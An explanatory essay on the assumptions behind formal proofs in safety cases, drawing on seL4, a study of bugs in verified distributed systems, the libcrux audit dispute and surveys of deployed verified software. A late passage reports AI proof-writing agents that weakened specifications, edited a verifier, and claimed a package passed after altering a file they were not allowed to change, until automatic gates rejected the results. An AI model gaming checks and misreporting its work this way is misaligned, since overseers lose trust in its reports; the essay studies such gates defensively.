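# Testing the assumptions behind formal proofs in safety cases

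## What does a proof about a system take for granted?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or chip design does what a written specification requires. Engineers state the requirement in a formal language, construct a proof that the code meets it, and run a proof assistant (a program such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle/HOL) to check every step. The proof covers all possible inputs, while testing covers only some. Software or hardware with such a proof is called a verified component. Two well-known examples are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. Proofs are also starting to take less human effort. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes cryptographic code for which AI agents did most of the proving. Lean checks the agents' proofs, so nobody has to trust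 the agents themselves.

A cheap proof and an expensive one deliver the same kind of result, which is a conditional:

*If A1, A2, …, An all hold, then the running system has property P.*

The proof shows that if A1 to An are true, then P is true. It gives no evidence that A1 to An are true. If one of them is false, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe P, though P may still hold by luck or because the case that would violate it never comes up. Everything that must be right for the conditional to apply to the running system is called the trusted base, or trusted computing base, where "trusted" means only "relied upon".

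Some assumptions are stated in the theorem as hypotheses. Others appear nowhere in the formal text, and a few fall in between. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of the seL4 kernel, gives an example of the last kind. Virtual memory is the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory, and it can also affect how the kernel reads its own. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers justify this by proving the conditions they think are necessary, but the machine-checked proof does not guarantee that those conditions are complete, and they write that on this point "you have to trust us".

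### The write gate

A small invented program makes the assumptions easier to see. The write gate receives requests of the form "write these bytes to this path" from software that nobody trusts, and it carries out a request only if the path lies inside one folder, `/work`. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that, for every request and every state of the modelled file system, a request that the gate accepts changes only a file inside `/work`. The property P that the owner of the machine wants is that no request ever changes a file outside `/work`. To get from the theorem to P, the owner needs five assumptions:

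- **A1.** The specification defines "inside" rightly, including for links, which are entries in a folder that point to somewhere else.
- **A2.** Every write request passes through the gate.
- **A3.** The operating system treats paths as the proof's model does.
- **A4.** The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the compiler produces machine code that does what the source code does.
- **A5.** The hardware executes as its documentation states.

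Each of the five belongs to a different kind, and published lists for real systems contain the same kinds under various names.

### The five kinds of assumption

**The specification** is the formal statement of what the component must do. For the gate, the easiest definition of "inside" is that the text of the path begins with `/work/`. It is easy to prove that the gate meets that definition, and the proof stays valid when somebody places in `/work` a link called `notes` that points to the system's configuration folder. The path `/work/notes/hosts` begins with `/work/`, so the gate accepts it, and the write goes outside `/work`. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, calls this danger a correct proof of a wrong specification. The defence there is human review of the specification against the published standard.

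A specification can also be vacuous. In *SoK*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) surveyed verification work on zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. They point out that a vacuous or misstated theorem passes the checker but establishes nothing. If the gate's theorem mistakenly assumed a file system that cannot exist, it would hold for any gate.

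More often the specification is correct but incomplete. A gate that refuses every request satisfies P. The cryptographic code in *Scaling Verification* follows a style meant to stop secrets from leaking through running time, but the proofs cover only whether the code computes the right answers and never aborts. In *Pre-QED* (2026), the specification is a fuzz harness, a small program that someone wrote earlier to feed generated inputs to a software library. Reusing the harness saves writing a specification from scratch, but the proof covers only the calls the harness makes. The seL4 developers warn that users may expect behaviour from the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. Nuclear regulators state in a common position, published by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that mathematical analysis can establish validity only against some reference, and that the reference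 may not reflect what nuclear safety needs.

**The shim** is unverified code that connects the verified component to the operating system, network, disk or user. The gate's shim reads a request from the network, decodes it into a path, passes the path to the gate and calls the operating system if the gate approves. A2 fails if a maintenance script can access the disk without going through the gate. It also fails if the shim decodes the path again after the gate has approved it, because the path that reaches the disk is then different from the one the gate approved.

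*From Rocq to Metal* (2026) deliberately draws this boundary for the software of a small embedded device. New features extend the proved part, whereas the shim, the unverified code that polls for events and carries out effects, changes only when the device gains a new hardware action or low-level operation. That keeps the shim small but does not eliminate it. By its developers' count, seL4 still depends on about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code that the current proof leaves out. Sometimes the shim does not exist yet when the proof is finished. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks C code used to monitor other systems. The tool makes several implicit assumptions about the functions that run when a monitor fires. The users who write those functions are responsible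 for meeting these assumptions but may never read them.

**The environment model** is the proof's formal description of what lies outside the component. *Pre-QED* needs one for the RISC-V processor and another for single-threaded Linux processes. The cryptographic proofs in *Scaling Verification* rely on axioms for parts of Rust's standard library. They also rely on axioms for special processor instructions, which the team transcribed from the manufacturers' reference documents. Both the transcriptions and the documents could contain mistakes.

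Suppose the file system in the gate's model does not change while the gate works. On a real machine, another program can replace an ordinary folder with a link between the gate's check and the write. The bytes can then go to the wrong place even if the definition of "inside" is flawless. seL4 has a similar problem with direct memory access, which lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. The proof has to assume that such devices are absent or do not misbehave.

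**The toolchain** consists of the programs that check the proof and turn the verified source into running code. To check proofs, *Pre-QED* relies on the Rocq checker and the compiler, operating system and hardware beneath it. Trusting these means that its proofs, typically about 600,000 lines long, need essentially no human review. Kolozyan and colleagues add that many projects pass hard steps to an automatic solver. Even where the solver returns a certificate that the proof assistant can check, the translation of the question into the solver's language may still have to be trusted. The seL4 developers think a checking error is unlikely and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions instead.

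The compiler deserves more suspicion because the proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* are about source code, while an unverified compiler produces the code that runs. A bug in code generation could therefore break a guarantee that holds at the source level. One remedy is a verified compiler such as CompCert. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use for nuclear control software, where the developers strictly avoid CompCert extensions that lack a proof. CompCert's own proof also has a trusted base. For some processor types, the seL4 project instead uses an automatic tool to verify the compiled binary against the C code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler or the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces together.

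The last layer is **hardware**. The seL4 proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the machine, that it runs within its operating conditions and that it works as the formal model predicts. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory invalidates that prediction. Engineers can also prove properties of the hardware. *Granite* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that a processor design meets a contract of roughly 700 lines, which describes what a fragment of RISC-V computes and what it may leak. This proof removes the processor design from the trusted base, which still includes the models of the memory system and the outside world, the proof-checking kernel (the small core of Rocq that accepts or rejects proofs) and the program that prints the circuit in a standard hardware language. The contract also remains in the trusted base unless a software proof built on top of it removes it.

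Granite shows that the trusted base is partly a matter of choice. Proving more can shrink it or replace one item with another, so Kolozyan and colleagues treat it as depending on both the system and the verification method. However, the seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that these "have to be validated by other means".

### Safety cases, legs and defeaters

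Those other means must be part of the overall argument that a system is fit to use. In high-hazard industries, this argument is usually a safety case, which ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify safety at each stage of an installation's life. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) lay out such arguments as a tree in *Assurance 2.0*. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence is at the leaves. If a step is valid only under some condition, that condition appears as a side claim and needs its own evidence. In a safety case for the write gate, the machine-checked proof would support the claim that no request changes a file outside `/work`, with A1 to A5 as side claims. Without evidence for A1 to A5, the case would be incomplete, however good the proof.

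A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step or a premise in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak or has a gap, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. For example, "Nobody has checked what the gate does with links" undercuts the case for the gate, while a log entry showing a write to the configuration folder rebuts it. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters as systematically as safety engineers search for hazards, and to record how they dealt with each one.

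A leg is one self-contained line of argument for a claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, describe it as assumptions, evidence and reasoning that together support the claim at a certain level of confidence. Their example combines a leg of statistical testing with a leg of logical proof, a pairing that a 1997 British defence standard had also suggested. Regulators sometimes use the word more loosely. In ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), one leg shows that the supplier produced the system well and the other shows that independent people examined it thoroughly, and statistical testing may be part of both.

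### Two uses of testing

Testing can enter a safety case that already contains a proof in two quite different places.

Testing can form a second leg, a separate argument for the same claim. For the gate, that means running the complete system on a large sample of realistic requests, counting the writes that land outside `/work`, and inferring from a clean run that the failure rate is below, say, one in a thousand. This inference does not depend on the proof, but it has its own assumptions, chiefly that the sample resembles real use and that the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each outcome was right, is correct. Littlewood and Wright stress that doubts about the two legs are likely to be connected, because an error in the specification tends to appear in the oracle too. If the testers also judge "inside" by the first letters of the path, their oracle will accept the write through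 `notes`, just as the proof did. The amount a second leg adds therefore needs careful calculation, and in some of their worked examples it is almost nothing.

The other use of tests is to support the premises of the proof. Testers check A1 to A5 one at a time and attach the results to the side claims. They might plant links in `/work` and look at which file on the disk actually changed, or compare how the operating system and the model treat thousands of odd paths. Kolozyan and colleagues give an example from Jolt, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. To check that a hand-written model of part of Jolt matched the real code, the verifiers compared the outputs of the two. They used every possible input where a table had at most 2^16 (65,536) entries, and random inputs where exhaustive comparison was not feasible. The comparison showed that the model matched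 the code for the small tables, but for the large ones that premise is well supported but still open to doubt.

A failed test also means something different in each use. A write outside `/work` during the statistical run refutes the claim that the gate never lets one through. A mismatch between the model and the operating system may not have caused any harm yet, but it shows that the proof does not apply to this machine, so the proof cannot support the safety case until someone repairs the model or the code.

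Testing effort is better spent on a proof's assumptions, which the proof cannot check, than on the behaviour it covers. Running ten thousand generated paths through the gate's decision procedure mostly repeats what the proof has already shown, since the theorem covers every path. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found bugs at the edges of three verified systems and none in the proved protocols. Its testing toolkit therefore leaves the verified components alone and concentrates on the interface between verified and unverified code.

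However, those ten thousand paths run through a real compiler and a real processor, so they also exercise A4 and A5 a little. Tests of the whole system can also fail because of an assumption that nobody wrote down, which tests aimed at the five listed assumptions are unlikely to reveal.

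## Where have the faults in verified systems been found?

Few people have searched for faults in verified systems and published their findings. The most systematic search is still the 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, and its results depend on where the researchers looked.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are distributed systems, in which several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. IronFleet and Verdi set out to prove that clients see the group of servers as a single machine. Chapar proved a weaker property, causal consistency, under which nobody sees an effect before its cause. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code each.

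Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation to work out what each system assumed. They then tried to violate those assumptions with hand-written tests and with a fuzzer that reordered and duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and made calls to the operating system fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs already known from unverified systems. They spent more than eight months on this and searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols as well. They found 16 bugs:

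| Where | Bugs | An assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shim, communication | 5 | One read from the network returns a whole request |
| Shim, disk | 3 | A write to disk either completes or leaves no trace |
| Shim, resource limits | 3 | Every message fits into one packet |
| Specification | 2 | The specification demands everything the code is meant to do |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool notices when the prover crashes |
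| Proved protocols | 0 | |

One of the communication bugs shows how a system can fail even though its proof is correct. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder packets, but the algorithm they implemented assumes a reliable network. A repeated packet could therefore make a server apply an old update on top of a newer one, which breaks causal consistency, the property the developers had proved. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers correctly answered that causal consistency holds if the communication properties in their formal model hold, but those properties did not hold on a real network.

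All three disk bugs were in Verdi, the only one of the systems that writes its data to disk. Verdi's shim saved a snapshot of the server's state after every 1,000 events, but it cleared the old snapshot before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between the two steps lost data. During a restart, the shim also treated any failure to open the snapshot file as a missing snapshot, so a brief shortage of memory could make the server answer as if earlier operations had never happened.

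The resource bugs are harder to classify. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The crash occurred in an OCaml function that the proof assistant had generated from verified source. The proof covers what the function returns but not how much memory it needs. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because the failure happens in the runtime system. One could equally count it against the proved code, because the specification leaves out memory use. Their count of zero bugs in the proved protocols therefore means that the protocol logic was right, even though generated code crashed.

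Five of the eleven shim bugs could produce wrong answers or lose data. The other six made servers crash, hang or withhold updates. These six still matter to users, but they contradicted no theorem, because neither Verdi nor Chapar had a proof that its servers keep responding.

The two specification bugs caused no wrong behaviour. IronFleet's code correctly ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof check still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include this property, and they added a comment to the source code to make this clear. The other specification bug was in an example client for Chapar, where an assertion repeated the condition that the program had just tested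 and so could never fail.

Two of the tool bugs together meant that IronFleet's build tool would have accepted any program, including one with a false assertion. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output before the crash message, reported success and built the program. The third bug made the verifier report no errors after a user had interrupted it halfway. None of the three was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

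### How much weight does the zero carry?

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 reported bugs, 12 (about 2%) were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. At that rate, a search that found 16 bugs would probably find no protocol bugs even if the proofs had prevented none.

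A fairer comparison leaves out bugs in the large management tools and storage layers that the verified prototypes lack. Of the 58 communication, recovery, logging and protocol bugs that remain, 12, or about a fifth, were in protocols. If the faults in the verified systems had followed the same pattern, the chance that none of the eleven bugs would be in a protocol would be (46/58)^11, or about 8%. This calculation is rough, since user reports and a directed search turn up different faults, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly. But it suggests that the proofs made a difference, as does the fact that months of deliberate searching found no protocol bugs.

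There is also a good reason to expect this pattern. Fonseca and colleagues argue that a verified component can violate a proved property only if its developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide the first. A single mistake in a shim is enough to cause a violation. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

The researchers excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from the study. They observe that the faulty interface code typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, but they did not search most of the rest of that base. Their results support testing the interface code before the proved protocol, but give much less reason to test it before the processor.

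### The libcrux library

A second body of evidence comes from a dispute in cryptography. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. The library includes ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, both standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen's tool hax translates the Rust code into F*, a language for writing specifications and proofs that an automatic solver checks.

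In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two machines. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), both had ARM processors, but one ran Alpine Linux and the other was a Mac. Some ARM processors have an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a hash function that libcrux's key and signature algorithms both depend on. For processors without it, libcrux contained a handwritten substitute that nobody had verified. According to the security advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the substitute passed on the wrong arguments, which corrupted the hash values and caused incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

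Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan had written the substitute. The proof did not cover the faulty code, and he explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the modern ARM machines he used for testing never ran it.

Nadim Kobeissi of the audit firm Symbolic Software then began to examine Cryspen's libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code, and the other four are in specifications and proofs for code that was supposed to be verified.

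The nine include some very ordinary programming mistakes:

- hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter and compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would silently return to zero and reuse values that must never repeat.
- A verified decryption function correctly returned an error when somebody had tampered with a message. The unverified wrapper around it turned the error into a crash, although the correct handling was there on the next line, commented out.
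- The ML-DSA verifier was supposed to reject signatures whose numbers were too large, but somebody had doubled one constant in the limit. As Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) shows, no signature that the program can read in exceeds the doubled limit, so the check never rejects anything.
- Two versions of the code for different processors disagreed about the order of bytes, which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

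The wrapper is a useful case for testers because the verified function worked correctly. A test of the function alone would have passed, but sending one malformed message through the wrapper would have exposed the fault.

### Faults on the verified side

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes three of the four other faults, and all three are in ML-KEM. "CE Labs" is Kobeissi's name for Cryspen.

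To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to *d* bits and later expands them. The standard expands a compressed number *y* by computing *q·y*/2^*d*, where *q* is 3329, and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly in whole-number arithmetic, one adds half the divisor, 2^(*d*−1), before dividing. The specification instead added 1664, which is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3329. The author had evidently used it for both. With *d* = 4, the specification expands 0 to 104 instead of 0.

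With *d* = 11, the specification and the standard agree on roughly two inputs in three, including 0, so Symbolic Software overstates the fault when it writes that they disagree on every input. The specification was still wrong, and had been since August 2024, while the Rust code used the correct constant all along.

The second fault was a missing step in the specification of encryption, so the specification added two polynomials in incompatible representations. Again, the Rust code was right. The third was a lemma, a supporting statement in a proof, that certain 12-bit values all fit into one bit. The fourth was in ML-DSA, where the specification of a multiplication ignored its second argument and squared the first.

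A proof check should have caught at least the false lemma, but the check never ran. F* can "admit" a module, which means it accepts the module's proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software reports that the libcrux build admitted slow modules by default and that no automated job in the repository ever turned on the full check. It also reports that a status table still listed the module with the false lemma as verified for correctness. The modules that would have exposed the two ML-KEM specification faults were not fully checked either.

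Even a full check would have missed the multiplication fault, because the solver did not have access to the faulty definition. It used unproved axioms that describe correct multiplication, so the mistake may never have led to an incorrect proof. But the axioms contradict the definition, and a logical system that contains a contradiction can in principle prove anything.

A4, the write gate's toolchain assumption, must therefore also include that somebody has run the proof checker on this version of the code with checking switched on. IronFleet's build tool had a similar fault, reporting a successful verification that had not taken place.

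### Cryspen's reply and the HACL* record

Cryspen answered the first findings on 12 February 2026. In that reply, Bhargavan agrees that verified software can have bugs. He says they usually turn up in platform-specific stubs, wrappers and interface code, while large verified components have stayed free of them. He cites as evidence the record of HACL*, an older cryptographic library developed jointly by Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Firefox and Linux use code from it.

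HACL* consists of 245,000 lines of verified F*, which a compiler turns into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C stubs, a little over 1% of the total, connect this code to its surroundings. In nine years of use, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More commonly, users found bugs in the stubs, for example in how they handled byte order on platforms the project did not test. Bhargavan reports no bug in the verified code. This record comes from the project itself and gives no count of the stub bugs, but few verified systems have had as many years of outside use and review.

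Bhargavan replied that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM faults within days and the multiplication fault on 19 February. The reply therefore predates all four findings on the verified side and most of the sixteen revisions of Kobeissi's paper made by 25 June.

Cryspen's later responses mostly concern fixes and disclosure, and they do not settle the argument about the four faults in specifications and proofs. Its advisory, *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (GCVE, 2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen also credited the discoverer when it corrected two errors in the ML-DSA verifier on 4 March. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that openly takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan admitting to The Register that "we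 did not do great with these advisories".

Kobeissi has meanwhile moved on to the verification tools. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects and examined hax. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, describes the problem with hax as verification that takes place but covers less than it seems to. Cryspen's posts about hax, including *hax 0.4* (Cryspen, 2026), do not mention the papers, but they report better testing of the models of Rust's core library, which are among the assumptions that hax proofs depend on.

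Cryspen and Kobeissi disagree partly about what "verified code" means. If it means the program that runs, Cryspen has a fair point, because none of the four faults on the verified side is known to have made libcrux compute a wrong result. Kobeissi is right if it means everything a user relies on when told that the library is verified, because a proof against a wrong specification would not have shown that the code meets the standard.

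Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification of all the code before anyone merges it, but Symbolic Software names the build setting that skips the slow modules and reports that nothing in the repository turns it off. Symbolic Software's account deserves more weight on this point because anyone with a copy of the repository can check it. The status of ML-DSA is clearer. Its build file listed 27 modules for verification and admitted the rest without proof, including the top-level code for key generation, signing and checking signatures.

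Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure as in Cryspen's software. The projects differed in how they documented the limits of verification and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### Thirty-two systems in use

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were prototypes, and libcrux is still a pre-release library. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold et al., 2026) surveys a wider range of verified systems, all of them in use. It covers 32 systems, chosen from 65 candidates drawn from the literature and a questionnaire. They range from compilers and operating systems to fighter aircraft and an airport shuttle.

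In 22 of the 32 projects, the team relied on something unverified. Sometimes this was deliberate. The HACL* developers, for instance, compile their C code with the unverified compiler GCC because it produces faster programs than the verified CompCert. Other teams relied on the step that turns a proof assistant's output into runnable code, or on requirements written in plain language. The developers of Ironclad Apps, a set of secure network applications, assumed that future users would not attempt certain malicious actions.

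The figure of 22 measures only dependence on assumptions, but the survey also records a few cases where the assumptions failed. CoCon is a system for managing the review of conference papers, and its developers proved that it keeps confidential information confidential. During its second conference, a bug was discovered that made privacy violations possible. The bug was in the web interface, outside the verified core. In the write gate, this would be a failure of A2. Huang and colleagues conclude that CoCon's interface layer and other trusted components need verification too.

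Ironclad Apps reports faults in two other kinds of assumption. Manual inspection found three bugs in its specification, and the team also found a bug in the verification tools. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, analysts compared the software of the main reactor protection system with its specification and raised about 2,000 comments. About 40% of these led to minor changes or checks of the specification, but none revealed a major problem. Verification itself can evidently reveal specification faults, provided that somebody compares the formal text with what the system is for.

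The survey probably understates how often assumptions fail, because Huang and colleagues relied largely on publications by the projects' own developers, who tend to write about successes. They also found little information on what happened after the first release, or on whether developers verified later updates. A shim that was correct at launch can become incorrect when someone adds a feature or moves the program to a new processor.

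### Counts without a denominator

The proportion of recorded faults in each part of a system does not show how much testing effort that part needs, partly because some faults are much easier to notice than others. For example, 11 of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in shims, but this does not justify spending eleven-sixteenths of testing effort there. A faulty shim may crash a server, and then somebody reports it, whereas a faulty specification causes no symptoms as long as the code is right. The wrong constant in ML-KEM's specification remained for about eighteen months and was found only when a critical reader compared the text with the standard. Records that depend on users' reports, like that of HACL*, are therefore likely to undercount specification faults.

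The counts also can't be used to estimate how often each kind of assumption fails, because the records don't include how many assumptions people examined, how hard they looked, or how likely they were to notice a fault. Kobeissi's thirteen findings come from a search for faults in one company's libraries, and nobody has published a comparable search of a random sample of verified software. The records contain almost nothing about operating systems, processors and proof-checking kernels, because hardly anyone whose work they cover examined those.

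The records show testers where assumptions have failed before: wrappers that mishandle errors, substitute code for unusual processors, recovery after a crash, limits on size and memory, specifications that nobody compared with the standard, and proof checks that never ran. This is enough reason for the owner of the write gate to examine the shim and the definition of "inside" early, but it doesn't provide a probability that A1 or A2 is true.

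## How are a proof's assumptions found and listed?

The owner of the write gate can test assumptions A1 to A5 because somebody wrote them down. Developers, proof assistants and outside critics can all add to such a list, and each tends to miss different assumptions.

### Lists that developers publish

The seL4 developers publish seven assumptions about the kernel and its surroundings, plus two about logic and the proof assistant. In the best entries, they explain what follows from the assumption. For direct memory access, they write that users must verify the driver of any device that uses it, or the proof does not apply. The entry on side channels, which are indirect routes such as running time through which secrets can leak, applies only to the proof of confidentiality. That proof assumes that the hardware model contains every relevant route. The developers state that they know this is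 false, so the theorem covers only the routes in the model, which do not include timing.

The trust section of *Scaling Verification* also makes no claim about side channels. Microsoft's SymCrypt library, which contains the verified code, relies on separate fuzzing and analysis of the compiled program to check for them. The team trusts the Rust compiler, the two tools that translate Rust into Lean, and Lean's proof-checking kernel. The section also lists two assumptions that are not on the seL4 list: that the formal specification matches the published standard, and that programs calling the code meet its preconditions.

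The paper illustrates preconditions with a simplified function that computes the remainder when *x* is divided by 3329. The theorem about it holds only if *x* is below 6658. Lean checks such preconditions wherever one piece of verified code calls another. If outside programs can call a function, their developers have to meet its preconditions, and the proof cannot guarantee that they do.

The seL4 list has an entry for boot code, which must put the machine in the right initial state. The write gate's owner could use each list to look for gaps in A1 to A5. From the boot entry, the owner could ask what must be true when the gate starts, for instance that `/work` is a real folder and not a link. From the entry on callers, the owner could ask what the shim must guarantee about a path before handing it over.

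The soundness document for s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of verified arithmetic routines, gives a more systematic way to start. A proof connects a specification with a model, and its users assume that each of these formal objects corresponds to something real and informal. Checking both correspondences produces most of the listed assumptions about the system itself. Kolozyan and colleagues add the verification tools as a separate source of assumptions, which projects more easily under-report. They also warn that a project may assume a property it could have proved. The proofs for OpenVM, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, assume the soundness of the argument that connects its components.

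Murray and van Oorschot (2018) compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which helps only those who read it and comply. They divide assumptions into those the system's owner can enforce, those about an attacker's abilities, and those about the world, such as hardware meeting its specification. As an example of the first kind, one of seL4's security proofs requires the owner to switch off the mechanism that delivers device interrupts to programs. Checking this requires looking at the configuration, while checking the hardware requires experiments.

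An entry can also be true but too broad to show a tester where to begin. Bhargavan, for example, writes that users of HACL* must trust "any system libraries or unverified code we depend on". a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* is more useful because it lists the evidence for each layer separately, so a tester can quickly see which entries have the weakest support. On Linux, the developers compared the compiled routine with the proved one byte for byte. On Macs with Intel processors, they checked the exact bytes of the wrapper, but part of its behaviour remains outside the theorem. For code that the compiler merges into other functions, they trust the compiler.

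### What software can list

Proof assistants can produce part of the list automatically. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom that the proof uses, including those used only by a lemma several layers down. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms. An extra axiom appears if somebody has left a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, or if the proof uses `native_decide`, which settles a question by running compiled code and so requires trust in the compiler as well as the proof-checking kernel. *Scaling Verification* lists `native_decide` among its trusted tools, and anyone with the proofs can find out which theorems depend on it.

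Such a query finds only axioms. Suppose the gate's developers assume that no other program changes the file system while the gate is working. If they state this as an axiom, the query lists it. If they state it as a hypothesis, a reader can find it in the theorem. But if they define a model of the file system in which no other programs exist, somebody has to read the definitions to notice the assumption.

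Murray and van Oorschot found a real case of this in a formal model of ARM processors. ARM's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", meaning they may vary from one moment to the next, but the model represents them all by a single unspecified value that never changes. One could therefore almost certainly prove that a certain instruction always gives the same unknown result, even though the result can vary on a real processor. To notice this mismatch, someone would have to read about 7,000 lines of definitions closely. Murray and van Oorschot think it is probably harmless for the isolation properties that others proved with the model, but it would matter for a different theorem.

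Another quick check is to search for code marked as admitted without proof, although the marks can mislead. The false lemma in libcrux about 12-bit values entered the code in a change whose description included "remove admit". According to Symbolic Software, a developer had replaced explicit admissions with lemmas, one of them false. The build still admitted the whole module, so the proof procedure accepted every goal without trying to prove it. A search of that file for the word "admit" would have suggested progress. The comment at the top of the file still gave the status as "Lax", meaning not fully checked, which was more accurate than the project's status table.

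The build settings and the log of a full proof run are therefore better evidence than the source text. Developers can get such a log for every change through continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and checks the code after each edit. *TRUST ASSUMPTIONS* (2026), from a project that compiles smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), also instructs reviewers to confirm that the list of axioms is unchanged and justified, and to archive a generated report on the code's trust assumptions. Reviewers can also use an option that makes the build fail if any outside dependency remains unchecked.

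These checks matter more when AI agents write the proofs, because an agent can make a proof succeed by changing what it has to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes automatic gates that prevent this. In early setups, which never completed the task, the gates rejected a weakened specification and an edited verifier. In another run, an agent reported that a whole package had passed verification, but it had edited a file it was not supposed to change. The gate rejected the result, the system restored the file, and the same agent produced a version that passed in the next round. All 27 results that the gates finally accepted also passed when the researchers repeated verification in a fresh environment. The gates ensure that agents prove the statement they were given, but they also preserve any mistake people made in the specification before freezing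 it.

### Kobeissi's audit

Kobeissi used the thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs to define five ways verification fails at its boundary. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises these five ways. The table lists each with a fault from the two libraries and the kind of assumption that failed.

| What goes wrong | Example | Kind of assumption |
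|---|---|---|
| A processor-specific instruction does not behave as its model does | The faulty substitute for a SHA-3 instruction | Environment model |
| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs accepted a shared secret consisting only of zeros | Shim |
| A specification is consistent but omits a rule that users need | Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one | Specification |
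| Code that joins verified parts uses the wrong order or variable | Key generation altered a random seed before hashing it, not after | Shim |
| A specification or proof is wrong, often because nobody ran the check | The false lemma about 12-bit values | Specification and toolchain |

An attacker can force the shared secret in the second row to zero by sending a specially chosen public key, which makes the encryption keys derived from the secret predictable. The published standard requires programs to check for a zero secret and stop. This check is a single comparison, and no proof about the underlying arithmetic would reveal that it was missing.

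The audit that Kobeissi built on these types needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The auditor first maps the boundary by searching the source for annotations that exclude code from verification, and the build scripts for modules admitted without a full check. The auditor then compares the formal specification with the published standard, especially its constants, required steps and claimed bounds. The last two steps are to confirm that the proof obligations reach the solver and to compare the public claims with what the build does. Symbolic Software suggests that an honest public claim would include the caveats that only portions of the code are verified, against certain properties, and that security also depends on the compiler version, the processor and the operating system.

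Kobeissi designed the audit with these faults in mind, so one would expect it to catch the wrong constant, the missing step and the false lemma. For faults in unverified code, the map of the boundary only shows where to look, and somebody still has to test or read the code. A miscompiled program or one that runs out of memory also does not clearly fit any of the five types, since neither was among the thirteen findings.

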